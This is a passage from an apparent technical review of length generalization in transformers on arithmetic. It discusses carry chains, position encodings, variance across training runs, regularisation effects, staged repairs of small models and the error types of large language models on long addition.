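| 28 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

The PAPL model solved 99.9% of random 32-digit sums but only 2.6% of 32-digit sums with the longest carry chains. Both sets used the same positions, so untrained positions can't explain the difference. Accuracy fell gradually as the chains grew, without the sharp cut-off seen in the hypothetical model.

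The two methods also led to different faults. Filling in the units first removed all of the PUMA model's errors, so that model had a working rule for long carries and failed because it wrote some digits too early. In about a third of the cases that Kim and No analysed, it filled in the digit just above the chain before any digit within it. It wrote that digit as if a carry arrived when that column itself produced one, and as if none arrived otherwise. This was right in 441 cases and wrong in 310. Changing the order hardly helped the PAPL model, which suggests it had no reliable rule for long carries in either order.

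*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a test set for language models that also varies the carries at fixed lengths of two, four and six digits. Some sums have no carry, some have one isolated carry, and some carry across every column. Others have digits that suggest a long chain of carries but don't produce one, which could expose the shortcut that balanced sampling may encourage. Each kind has only 16 problems per length, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 0.83.

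Studies that sort problems by their carries don't always count the same thing. Both 888 + 777 and 381 + 619 have three carries in a row. In the first sum, every column creates its own carry, so the model never has to look more than one column to the right. In the second, a carry from the ones column passes through the other two. A test set sorted by consecutive carries would group these two problems together, even though a model that looks only one column to the right would solve only the first.

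Dividing errors into those with and without a carry is coarser still. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups and concluded that carries were not a major obstacle to generalization in their models. In long random sums, about half of all columns receive a carry, but only about 1% of these carries have passed through two or more columns that add up to 9. Their comparison is therefore good evidence about short carries but can't rule out a failure on long ones.

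## Addition trained to 40 digits: single runs against averages

Training runs that share an architecture and a training set can produce very different accuracy curves on the same test problems, so a published curve depends partly on which runs the researchers plot and how they combine them.

### The best of ten runs

In 2024, Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on sums of 1 to 40 digits, using reversed order and index hints. They compared rotary encoding, no encoding, FIRE and KerpleLog, which subtracts a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the distance. They trained ten models with each and tested them on sums of up to 100 digits, with 1,000 problems per length.

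FIRE, as explained earlier, uses a small network to turn distance and position into a bias on the attention score. For a token at position i that reads from d places back, the network's input is

log(cd + 1) / log(c · max(i, m) + 1),

where training sets the constants c and m. With markers, a 40-digit problem and its answer take up about 250 tokens, and a 100-digit problem about 600. If c = 1 and m is small, reading from halfway back gives an input of 0.87 at position 240 and 0.89 at position 600, so the network receives familiar values on longer problems. In the FIRE models, Zhou and colleagues also randomised the positions during training, as Ruoss and colleagues had done.

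The best FIRE run scored above 98% at 100 digits, while the best runs with the other three declined visibly beyond 60 digits. The FIRE result was a record at the time, though McLeish and colleagues surpassed it later that year. The test could have gone only one digit further, because there were 102 markers and a 100-digit problem needs 101, including one for a final carry.

Models trained on shorter sums did worse, even though they had more training examples, up to 120 million for the 10-digit models compared with 30 million for the 40-digit ones. The best FIRE run trained on at most 30 digits handled sums of up to 45 digits, the best trained on at most 20 handled up to 25, and the best trained on at most 10 handled up to 10.

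### The spread between runs

Zhou and colleagues trained ten FIRE models on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. All ten reached a training loss near zero after 10,000 of the 50,000 training steps. All were perfect on sums of up to 40 digits, the trained length, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. The best run could not be identified from performance up to 40 digits, so choosing it required testing on longer sums.

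Zhou and colleagues then trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of initial weights and five data orders. Accuracy on long sums varied considerably with data order, even for the same initial weights. Some initial weights gave good results with every order, which the researchers compare to a lucky ticket. With only three sets of weights, however, this could easily be chance. If every run had a 70% chance of success whatever its initial weights, at least one of the three sets would succeed with all five orders about 42% of the time.

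Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated during training, so a model saved at a different step could have a different curve. A larger model didn't noticeably reduce the variation.

The errors give some indication of the shape of the individual curves. In an analysis of ten FIRE runs at 100 digits, two runs had almost no right answers. In the other eight, more than 90% of the wrong answers contained only one wrong digit. If wrong digits occur independently and at a low rate, with an average of λ per answer, the share of wrong answers with exactly one wrong digit is

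λ / (e^λ − 1).

This is above 0.9 only if λ is below about 0.21, which corresponds to an exact match of at least 81%. Under this assumption, the eight runs would lose at most a fifth of their accuracy on average between 40 and 100 digits, which is a gradual decline. Their average could be lower if the errors aren't independent, for instance if a model tends to make exactly one mistake per answer. But a model that gets 100 of 101 digits right has still carried out nearly all the procedure.

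The other two runs scored near zero at 100 digits, which could have come from a sudden collapse just past 40 digits or a slow rise in error rate. One wrong digit in 20 is enough to bring exact match at 100 digits below 1%. In either case, untrained position numbers are an unlikely cause, because randomised positions had covered the longer range in training.

### Whether the errors come from finding the digits

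Zhou and colleagues argue that the main difficulty in length generalization is finding the two digits to add, and that adding them is comparatively easy. Their most direct evidence is the error described earlier, where models trained on 10 digits without markers often added neighbouring digits when given 11. The wrong digits in the answers show where the model read from.

Removing the markers from the 40-digit experiment also supports their view, because the sums and carries stay the same. Without markers, no position encoding worked beyond 40 digits. But models with FIRE or no position encoding already did poorly at 40 digits in every run, so their low scores on longer sums aren't a collapse past the training length. Models with rotary encoding or KerpleLog did moderately well at 40 digits and failed beyond it.

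The evidence is weaker for the models that had markers. Their errors were about equally common with and without a carry, so they weren't mainly dropping carries, which would cause errors only where a carry arrives. But they may have dropped carries and added false ones equally often.

On average, the FIRE errors at 100 digits were spread fairly evenly over all places, although some saved models made more errors at certain places. Zhou and colleagues found no systematic fault and suggest that attention occasionally fails at random. One such failure could make a model read the wrong digit, but an error in the addition itself could produce the same isolated mistake. The early stopping seen with the other encodings is a failure to find a position, not to match digits.

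The size of the errors would help to separate these causes. A wrong carry changes a digit by one, counting 9 to 0 as one step. If the model replaces one of the two digits it is adding with an unrelated random digit, only two in nine of the resulting errors are off by one. An experimenter could also compare each wrong digit with the sum of the neighbouring digits, as in the 11-digit case.

Carries also seem to matter. When Zhou and colleagues trained models to write the highest digit first, with markers still in place, all four encodings did worse on long sums. FIRE's accuracy declined beyond 60 digits, which they attribute to carries being harder to pass along in this order. Finding the digits may therefore be the main difficulty only when reversed order makes the carries easy.

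### An average that no run follows

Suppose we train ten models to add numbers of up to 40 digits. Each model is perfect up to some length and gets every longer sum wrong. Their limits are 45, 50, 55 and so on up to 90 digits. The table shows three ways of summarising their accuracy.

| Digits | Runs still perfect | Mean | Median | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
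| 50 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 70 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Mean accuracy declines steadily from 45 digits to just past 90, although every run collapses suddenly. Ten identical runs that each declined gradually could have the same mean. At 70 digits, for example, a mean of 0.5 could come from five perfect runs and five failed ones, or from ten runs that each solve half the problems.

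We can tell these cases apart if a paper reports the standard deviation between runs, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. In general, if the mean is μ and every run scores either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)), the largest possible for that mean.

The median preserves the sudden drop, from 1 up to 65 digits to 0.5 from 66 to 70 and 0 from 71. But it doesn't show that four runs still work at 71 digits and that four have already failed at 65. Cho and colleagues also used a median, counting a length as solved if the median accuracy of eight runs was above 95%. If each of their runs was either nearly perfect or failing, a length stopped counting as solved once four of the eight had failed, and some of the others may have worked on much longer sums.

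The best of ten shows what training can achieve, but not how often it does. If a share s of all runs succeeds at some length, the probability that at least one of ten does is

1 − (1 − s)¹⁰.

The probability that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 0.65 when one run in ten succeeds on average and 0.89 when one in five does. A near-perfect curve from the best of ten runs can therefore represent a result that most runs don't reach. Reporting the best of ten can also make a method look worse than it is. If 5% of runs succeed, a set of ten contains no success 60% of the time, and the method appears to fail altogether.

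Comparisons are even harder when the number of runs differs. If each run has a one in five chance of success, the best of five runs succeeds only 67% of the time. Zhou and colleagues used the best of five runs to compare FIRE models of different sizes trained on up to 40 digits. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits and outperformed one with 268 million. Given how much their runs varied, part of that difference could be luck.

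If researchers choose the best run separately at each length, the plotted curve may combine several runs. In the example above, the same run is best at every length, so this problem doesn't arise.

### Two clusters among 200 runs

Real training runs can divide into successes and failures much as in the example. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models on reversed addition with index hints and rotary encoding, using sums of up to 35 digits, and tested them on sums of 40 digits. They varied model size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads, and used 200 seeds for each size.

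At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high and one with low accuracy at 40 digits. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from the low cluster to the high one, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs that scored above 20% and the average accuracy of those runs also rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two to three layers, where successful runs appeared suddenly.

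For example, suppose successful runs score 0.9 and failed runs score 0. If the share of successes rises from 40% to 60% as models get larger, the mean rises from 0.36 to 0.54, but the median and the most common score both jump from 0 to 0.9. These jumps don't mean that a particular model size made the task possible, because many smaller models had already succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether scoring by exact match had created the clusters. For each problem, they took the largest loss on any token of the answer, with all earlier tokens given correctly, and averaged these values over the test problems. This score has no threshold between right and wrong, but the runs still formed two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation for sudden changes in accuracy therefore can't account for this result.

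These curves plot accuracy against model size, not test length, so they don't show directly how the mean would fall as sums get longer. The low cluster gives some evidence about individual runs. Zhao and colleagues trained all their models until they converged on sums of up to 35 digits. If runs in the low cluster were close to perfect at 35 digits, they lost most of their accuracy within the next five digits, which would be a sudden collapse. An average over both clusters would show a smaller drop, and after that it would depend on the length at which the successful runs began to fail.

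The mean can even fall while the successful runs improve. In a second task, Zhao and colleagues trained models to count through up to 30 numbers and tested them on 60. As they widened four-layer models, mean accuracy fell and then rose. The average among runs that scored above 50% rose throughout, so the mean dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

### How the training recipe changes the curve

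Regularisation methods are meant to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of regularisation can determine whether accuracy collapses, declines gradually or stays flat.

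They used SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, which had so far trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. Some of its layers use rotary encoding and the others use none. They restricted attention in the rotary layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens and trained the model on another billion tokens, still at the original length. The table shows its accuracy (in percent) at finding a short piece of information hidden in a longer text. The models in all rows started from the same weights and used the same texts.

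| Regularisation | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% dropout before normalisation | 100 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 75.4 | 18.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 20% dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94.4 | 36.6 |
| 30% dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

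Accuracy collapsed by twice the training length both with weight decay and with no regularisation. With 10% dropout after normalisation, it declined over several doublings of length, and with 30% it didn't decline within the tested range. Untrained rotary distances can't explain the collapse, because the restricted layers never attended further back than they had in training. However, on RULER, a broader set of long-text tasks, accuracy at the trained length was lower with 30% dropout after normalisation (74.1%) than with weight decay (83.5%).

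The placement matters because normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square. Dropout sets a fraction p of the values to zero and scales up the rest, which preserves the average but increases the mean square. If normalisation comes afterwards, it therefore shrinks the average during training but not in tests, where dropout is off. Vasylenko and colleagues derive the factor by which the average shrinks in training:

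1 / √(1 + κp/(1 − p)).

Here κ is the mean square of the values that dropout acts on, divided by the mean square of the whole vector without dropout. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the factor is about 0.91. Applying dropout after normalisation avoids this mismatch.

Accuracy beyond the training length also depended on how long the models were trained. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters from scratch on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on RULER at two to four times that length. With weight decay, the best model's accuracy on the longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then fell. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps and fell to almost half its maximum by the end of training. Vasylenko and colleagues describe this decline as overfitting to the training length.

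Unlike averaging the accuracies of several runs, averaging the weights of several saved versions of one model can change the model's behaviour. When Vasylenko and colleagues averaged ten saved versions of SmolLM3 with the restricted layers, accuracy at 8K rose from 0 to 41.2% without further training. With 20 versions, accuracy was 97.2% at 4K, 66.4% at 8K and 11.4% at 16K, a more gradual decline than the earlier sudden collapse.

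These experiments used text retrieval, and the results for addition differ. Zhou and colleagues found that 20% dropout severely reduced accuracy on long sums, while 10% made no significant difference. Moderate weight decay slightly increased the chance of a good run. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the harm from dropout to its usual placement before normalisation, but they didn't test this on addition. In their own experiments, dropout in that position was worse than no dropout for models trained from scratch, as the addition results would suggest, but it improved SmolLM3's accuracy at 8K from 0 to 82.2%.

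## From two-digit to three-digit addition: several faults behind one collapse

In many of the experiments so far, a single repair restored much of the accuracy on longer problems. But a model can have several faults at once, and if one of them spoils every answer, exact match can't reveal the others. Shintani examined such a case in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (March 2026), where OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data. A very small transformer learned to add two-digit numbers but failed on three-digit ones. Shintani repaired the faults one at a time and measured what remained.

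The training set contained all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 00 to 99. Each pair of tens digits appeared with all 100 pairs of units digits, of which 45 produce a carry and 55 don't. The training set therefore covered every single-column sum that three-digit addition requires, both with and without an incoming carry.

### The same sums in a longer layout

Shintani first tested the model on the same two-digit sums, padded with leading zeros to match the three-digit format. Exact match fell from 0.920 to 0.0008. The extra answer digit in this format explains very little of the drop. At a constant error rate per digit, a model that scores 0.920 on three-digit answers would score about 0.895 on four-digit ones.

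The table shows where each token of 47 + 85 = 132 stands when every number has a fixed width.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit layout | 4 | 7 | + | 8 | 5 | = | 1 | 3 | 2 | | | |
| Three-digit layout | 0 | 4 | 7 | + | 0 | 8 | 5 | = | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The sum grows from nine tokens to twelve, so positions 10 to 12 are untrained. All nine trained positions also change roles. Position 3, for example, held the plus sign and now holds a units digit. A low exact-match score doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Scoring the first answer digit separately would help, because the model predicts it from positions 1 to 8 only, so an error there can't come from an untrained position.

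Moving a problem to a new position can be enough to make accuracy collapse, even when its internal layout stays the same. In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, Yudin (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with learned absolute positions to add two numbers and give the remainder of their sum after division by 97. Accuracy was 99.0% when the expression began at position 0 but 0.7% when it began at position 8, which is no better than guessing, although the numbers had no more digits than before. Training also did not include the filler text that preceded the shifted expression, so the new position may not be the only cause.

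When Yudin trained models on expressions starting anywhere from position 10 to 70, accuracy was at least 97% at every tested position in that range. But it was only 5.7% at position 0 and 8.0% at position 8, so the drop had moved to the other end of the trained range. Yudin's summary score does not show where accuracy drops. The original model averaged 14.9% over seven starting positions because it solved nearly every problem at one and almost none at the other six.

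Training Shintani's model on both layouts raised its exact match on two-digit sums with leading zeros from 0.0008 to 0.443, and none of the other changes Shintani tried helped substantially. This only partly fixed the layout fault, and the model's accuracy in the original layout fell from 0.920 to 0.589. Such a small model apparently had trouble learning both layouts.

*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) found a similar drawback when it added 500 six-digit sums to the three-digit training set of a decoder-only model. Accuracy on six-digit sums reached only 0.59, and accuracy on three-digit sums fell.

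### The hundreds digit as a carry marker

Training on both layouts didn't help with real three-digit sums, such as 247 + 385, where exact match stayed at or near zero. Training now covered all the positions, but the hundreds digits of both operands were zero in every training example.

The hundreds digit of the answer is 1 in the 4,950 of the 10,000 training sums where the tens column produces a carry, and 0 in the other 5,050. A model can therefore answer every training problem correctly by treating this digit as a marker for the carry. Training does not require it to learn that the hundreds digits of the operands also contribute.

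Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, had already found this fault in a model with no layout problem. They trained small transformers on three-digit sums but padded every operand to five digits and every answer to six, so longer sums had the same layout. Accuracy was nearly 100% on new three-digit sums and zero on longer ones throughout training.

The wrong answers followed a simple rule in which the model ignored the thousands digits and added the rest correctly. For 1349 + 2705, it added 349 and 705 and wrote 1054 instead of 4054. Xu and colleagues compared the model's outputs with this rule for all pairs of numbers below 10,000 and found no differences. The top digit, here 1, contained only the carry from the hundreds column, as in Shintani's model.

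The same failure also occurred without longer numbers. In one variant, the units digit was always zero during training. The model then ignored nonzero units digits, scoring 0% on numbers that had them but still 100% on numbers ending in zero. The failure depends on which digit place was constant in the training data, and testing on longer numbers is only one way to vary such a place.

The theory in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* leads to the same rule. A model with absolute positions, trained on n-digit sums for long enough, should approximate

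f(a, b) = (a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ),

where a mod 10ⁿ is the number formed by the last n digits of a. For n = 2, the model would add 47 and 85 when given 247 + 385, and would answer 132 instead of 632. If either operand has a nonzero digit above the trained places, this answer is always wrong, which is enough to explain an exact match of zero. The theory assumes unlimited training and leaves out the layout fault, so it doesn't describe everything Shintani's model did.

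A model with this fault has a working rule for the tens column but doesn't apply it to the hundreds. Absolute positions let a model learn a separate rule for each place, and the random offsets in Abacus embeddings discourage this.

Shintani tested the carry-marker explanation by comparing logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. The logit margin is positive if the model scores the digit predicted by the carry-marker rule higher than the correct digit, and negative if it scores the correct digit higher. Shintani then trained models with extra problems that targeted this error, and control models with a matched set of extra data that didn't. The table gives averages over five seeds for three kinds of three-digit sum.

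| Kind of sum | Measure | Before repair | Control data | Targeted carry data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry into the hundreds | Logit margin | +288.0 | +335.9 | −109.9 |
| | Top two digits right | 0.0002 | 0.0012 | 0.6888 |
| | Exact match | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0332 |
| Carry into the hundreds | Logit margin | +98.9 | +101.7 | −105.2 |
| | Top two digits right | 0.0000 | 0.0014 | 0.5636 |
| | Exact match | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0.0450 |
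| Carry into the thousands | Logit margin | +238.8 | +271.5 | −30.1 |
| | Top two digits right | 0.0406 | 0.0208 | 0.3050 |
| | Exact match | 0.0072 | 0.0116 | 0.0250 |

The size of the margins is hard to interpret, but their sign changed only with the targeted data. The targeted models also received additional training, which could have improved their answers whatever its content. In the control, more training data alone made the preference for the carry marker slightly stronger.

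After the repair, the share of answers with the correct thousands and hundreds digits rose from almost zero to 69% for sums with no carry into the hundreds. This improvement would be hard to see from exact match alone, since no exact-match score rose above 0.05.

### Right upper digits with wrong lower digits

After the carry repair, most of the remaining errors were in the tens and units. When the top two digits were right, the bottom two were both right in only 5% to 8% of cases, compared with 1% for random guessing. This is surprising because the model had originally learned to produce tens and units digits from the same columns.

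A likely explanation is that the carry repair put the model in an unfamiliar situation. Shintani tested the lower digits given the upper ones, which fits an answer written from the highest digit down. In the original training, the hundreds digit was always 0 or 1. Once the model writes the 6 in 632, it has to continue from a hundreds digit it never saw in training. If so, this fault could hardly have appeared before the carry repair, because the model rarely wrote such a digit.

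Xu and colleagues' models still got the lower digits right on longer sums. In the main experiment, the model wrote the units first, so a wrong upper digit couldn't affect the lower ones. Models that wrote the highest digit first gave the same results, but they still wrote only a carry in the top place, so the lower digits followed a beginning familiar from training.

Shintani calls the problem conditional recomposition, meaning that the model must attach the right lower digits to upper digits that are already correct. Shintani tested this by comparing four kinds of additional training data. One taught only the upper digits, one only the lower digits, and one the lower digits together with the correct upper digits. The fourth was a matched control.

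In the one-layer model, teaching only the upper digits barely improved on the control, and teaching only the lower digits (tens and units) helped somewhat more. Teaching the lower digits together with the correct upper digits worked best for all three kinds of sum. Among answers with correct upper digits, it raised the share that were entirely correct by 0.25 to 0.29 over the control, compared with only about 0.10 for teaching the lower digits alone. The model therefore needed training in continuing from the correct upper digits, not just general training on the lower ones.

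Shintani repeated the comparison in a two-layer model with vectors of 32 numbers. The table shows exact match and, in brackets, the share of answers with the right upper digits that were entirely correct.

| Additional data | No carry into the hundreds | Carry into the hundreds | Carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control | 0.418 (0.524) | 0.496 (0.542) | 0.458 (0.546) |
| Upper digits only | 0.456 (0.577) | 0.540 (0.587) | 0.476 (0.577) |
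| Lower digits only | 0.535 (0.642) | 0.568 (0.617) | 0.530 (0.617) |
| Lower digits with upper digits | 0.733 (0.800) | 0.753 (0.801) | 0.716 (0.787) |

The order was the same, and the combined data beat the lower-digit data in all five pairs of runs for each kind of sum. If the two sets were equally good, this would happen by chance about one time in 32 for any one kind of sum.

The improvement came partly from the upper digits. Dividing exact match by the figure in brackets gives the approximate share of answers with the right upper digits. For sums with no carry into the hundreds, this share rose from about 0.80 with the control data to 0.92 with the combined data. Exact match rose by a factor of 1.75, which is roughly the upper digits' factor of 1.15 multiplied by the lower digits' factor of 1.53. The recomposition fault was therefore the larger of two problems that the combined data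 reduced.

### The remaining errors in the tens

In the two-layer model trained on the combined data, 95% to 97% of the wrong answers with correct upper digits had an error only in the tens digit. Shintani therefore ran another experiment with ten seeds, comparing a control with two problem sets designed to correct the tens digit. One set, "tenspolarity", accounted for whether the model tended to write too large or too small a digit.

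| Additional data | No carry into the hundreds | Carry into the hundreds | Carry into the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.706 | 0.749 | 0.664 |
| "Tensboundary" | 0.757 | 0.858 | 0.767 |
| "Tenspolarity" | 0.797 | 0.855 | 0.822 |

On the hardest sums, which carry into the thousands, exact match rose from 0.664 to 0.822. "Tenspolarity" beat both alternatives on these sums in nine of the ten paired runs. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win at least nine of ten such comparisons about 1% of the time. On sums with a carry into the hundreds, "tensboundary" was slightly better.

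Shintani describes the remaining fault as an error whose direction depends on the carry. For the first two kinds of sum, the control model's tens digit was on average 2.1 too low when the tens column produced no carry and 1.3 too high when it did. With "tenspolarity", these averages shrank to 1.5 and 1.0.

However, random mistakes would show a similar pattern. In a column of random digits, the answer digit averages about 6.1 when there is no carry out of the column and about 2.8 when there is one. If the model made mistakes equally often on every digit and replaced the right digit with any of the other nine at random, the wrong digits would be too low by 1.8 on average without a carry and too high by 1.9 with one. If Shintani's averages describe answers with a wrong tens digit, they are weak evidence for a special fault in direction. The gain from "tenspolarity" over both alternatives on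 the hardest sums is better evidence, though it doesn't establish why that data worked.

### Why exact match showed only one fault

Exact match on these sums is the product of two factors:

P(exact) = P(upper right) × P(lower right given upper right).

Before the carry repair, the first factor was 0.0002 for sums with no carry into the hundreds, so exact match would have been only 0.0002 even with perfect lower digits. After the repair, the product is 0.689 × 0.048 = 0.033. Almost every later improvement in exact match required the carry repair, but the repair alone raised the score only slightly.

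The sudden drop in Shintani's first test correctly pointed to a layout fault, since the numbers and the arithmetic hadn't changed. But finding the right positions wouldn't have been enough for the model to add three-digit numbers. A correct diagnosis of an index fault can leave out most of what prevents a model from solving longer problems. Exact match couldn't show the model's other faults because it was already zero.

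The order of the stages also depends partly on the measurement. The model may have had the layout and carry faults from the start. Shintani discovered the faults in the order that repairs exposed them, and scoring each digit separately could have revealed some of them sooner. The recomposition fault may be an exception if, as suggested above, it arises only when the model writes unfamiliar upper digits.

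A later example comes from multiplication. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer model with about 10.6 million parameters scored 0.0% on multi-digit products. Its written steps showed that it could usually multiply the single digits and add the right number of zeros, as in 900 × 40 = 36,000. It failed at the last line, where it had to add as many as nine of these products in one step. The paper attributes this to the model's limited depth, but inspecting the written steps can't prove that. Having the model write a running total after each product would test the explanation. Cho and colleagues found that running totals helped models add many numbers.

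Models that make the same visible error may also need different repairs. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked language models to count lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen models and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 often replaced an odd count with a nearby even one. Rescaling the output of one late layer corrected 20% to 25% of the errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma.

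The repair also damaged correct answers, and in one test on a Qwen model it fixed 84 cases but broke 182. When the models answered wrongly, Ait Hou and colleagues could still recover the true count from the models' internal activity in 85% to 96% of cases, so the wrong answers were poor evidence that the models had failed to count. In one comparison, a Qwen model was right on all lists of 10 items but only 5% of lists of 11. Anyone who tested only those two lengths might report a collapse with length, but the model did better again on longer lists with an even number of items.

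### How far the result extends

Shintani worked alone and used only one- and two-layer models. The experiments test sums only one digit longer than those in training, so they don't show how accuracy changes beyond three digits. Exact match was near zero at three digits, but we can't tell whether a repaired model would collapse or decline gradually on longer sums. The original model also got 8% of two-digit sums wrong, even though its training set contained all of them.

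Shintani's comparison of position encodings is weaker evidence than the sequence of repairs. It used simplified versions of the digit-place methods that worked in larger models. Several learned even the two-digit sums poorly, so we can infer little about the original methods from their failure on three digits. Similarly, a variant in Yudin's study with an ALiBi-style bias scored only 21.4% on the ordinary test, so its results at other positions can't show whether relative positions would have prevented the collapse.

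The evidence for a carry marker comes from the model's answers, its logits and summaries of its attention. Shintani did not trace the calculation through the individual weights. The matched controls make it unlikely that extra training alone produced the improvements, but they don't identify the mechanism inside the model.

The targeted data also changed what the experiments measured. Two-digit sums don't show a model that the hundreds digit can be 6, so the added data had to supply that information. The later scores therefore show what the model still needed to learn, but they aren't evidence that it generalized from two digits to three without help.

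Earlier work had shown that a few long examples can strongly affect a model. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), models trained to multiply five-digit by three-digit numbers could multiply 35-digit by three-digit numbers after researchers added 50 examples of that size to the training set. Fewer than 25 were not enough. Extending multiplication to only six digits took about ten examples. These results concern a single kind of added data, so they don't separate faults as Shintani's matched comparisons do.

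No known later study has repeated all four stages. Evidence from Xu and colleagues supports the carry-marker fault in a different model and layout, but only Shintani's experiments support the recomposition and tens faults. These two faults may depend on the models' very small size or on the order in which the models write the digits. Repeating the repairs with units-first answers would test the second possibility, because the model would then finish the lower digits before writing an unfamiliar hundreds digit.

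## Large language models adding up to 100 digits: gradual decline from mixed errors

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained the models themselves and knew the longest problem in the training data. Companies rarely publish the training data of commercial language models such as GPT-5, so outsiders don't know the longest sum it contains. We can still plot such a model's accuracy against the length of the sum, but we don't know where on the plot the training length falls.

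In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) measured these curves for several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model to write only their sum. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, ignoring commas and any surrounding words.

Accuracy declined gradually as the numbers got longer, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Some of this fluctuation is unavoidable with 100 problems per length, since the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.04 when the true accuracy is 0.8. Only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code avoided the decline. It usually computed the sum with a short Python script, and its few errors came from not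 using the script or from miscopying the result.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current systems. No known study has repeated the full test on 2026 models. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each multiplied seven pairs of numbers, the largest with nine digits each, five times without a mistake. Newer models are probably better at addition too, but seven multiplications can't show how accuracy changes as numbers grow to 100 digits.

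### What "beyond the training length" can mean

For a commercial model, the length up to which sums are common in the data might be a more useful definition of training length than the length of the longest sum. A few very long sums in scraped text would teach a model little, just as McLeish and colleagues' models learned little from digit places that were rarely trained. If sums become gradually rarer as they get longer, there is no sharp boundary, and accuracy could decline gradually for that reason alone.

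The only boundary companies publish is the context window, the longest text a model accepts. A 100-digit problem and its answer contain about 300 digits, while the context windows of these models hold 100,000 tokens or more. The models had almost certainly trained on every position and distance in the test many times, so untrained positions are very unlikely to have caused the errors.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, labels the operand lengths in its problems as in-domain or out-of-domain. When a model's training data is undisclosed, these labels can only reflect the benchmark's own division, which may not match the lengths the model was trained on.

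### Shifted numbers and close carries

Bie and colleagues found that two kinds of mistake account for most wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number relative to the other. For 555555 + 123456, the right answer is 679011. A model that shifts the second number one place to the right adds 5555550 + 123456 instead and writes 5679006.

To detect such errors, they calculated the sums that would result from shifts of up to ten places in either direction. A wrong answer counted as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of one of these sums. They didn't require a longer match because models tend to make further mistakes after a shift. A random answer would match one of the 20 shifted sums about 0.002% of the time.

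A close-carry error is an extra or missing carry from a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry it receives. For example, an answer to 10 + 19 = 29 that starts with 3 has an extra carry, and an answer to 11 + 19 = 30 that starts with 2 is missing one. Bie and colleagues checked only the leftmost wrong digit. They counted it as a close-carry error if it was one too high and the column to its right added up to 9, or if it was one too low and that column added up to 10.

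If the first wrong digit were random, it would pass this test only about 2% of the time. Even if the models made carry mistakes equally often in every column, only about 19% of those mistakes would involve a total of 9 or 10. In the data, these combinations were much more common than any other.

Close carries and misalignments together accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest share was 55.6%, for Gemma 3 27B. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments. On sums of 40 to 80 digits, most models' wrong answers fell into two groups by edit distance, one close to the right answer and one far from it. Close carries made up much of the first group and misalignments much of the second.

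Misalignment is an index failure, related to the neighbouring-digit errors of the small models described earlier. An index failure therefore causes most of the gradual decline in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the shape test would have suggested a missing procedure.

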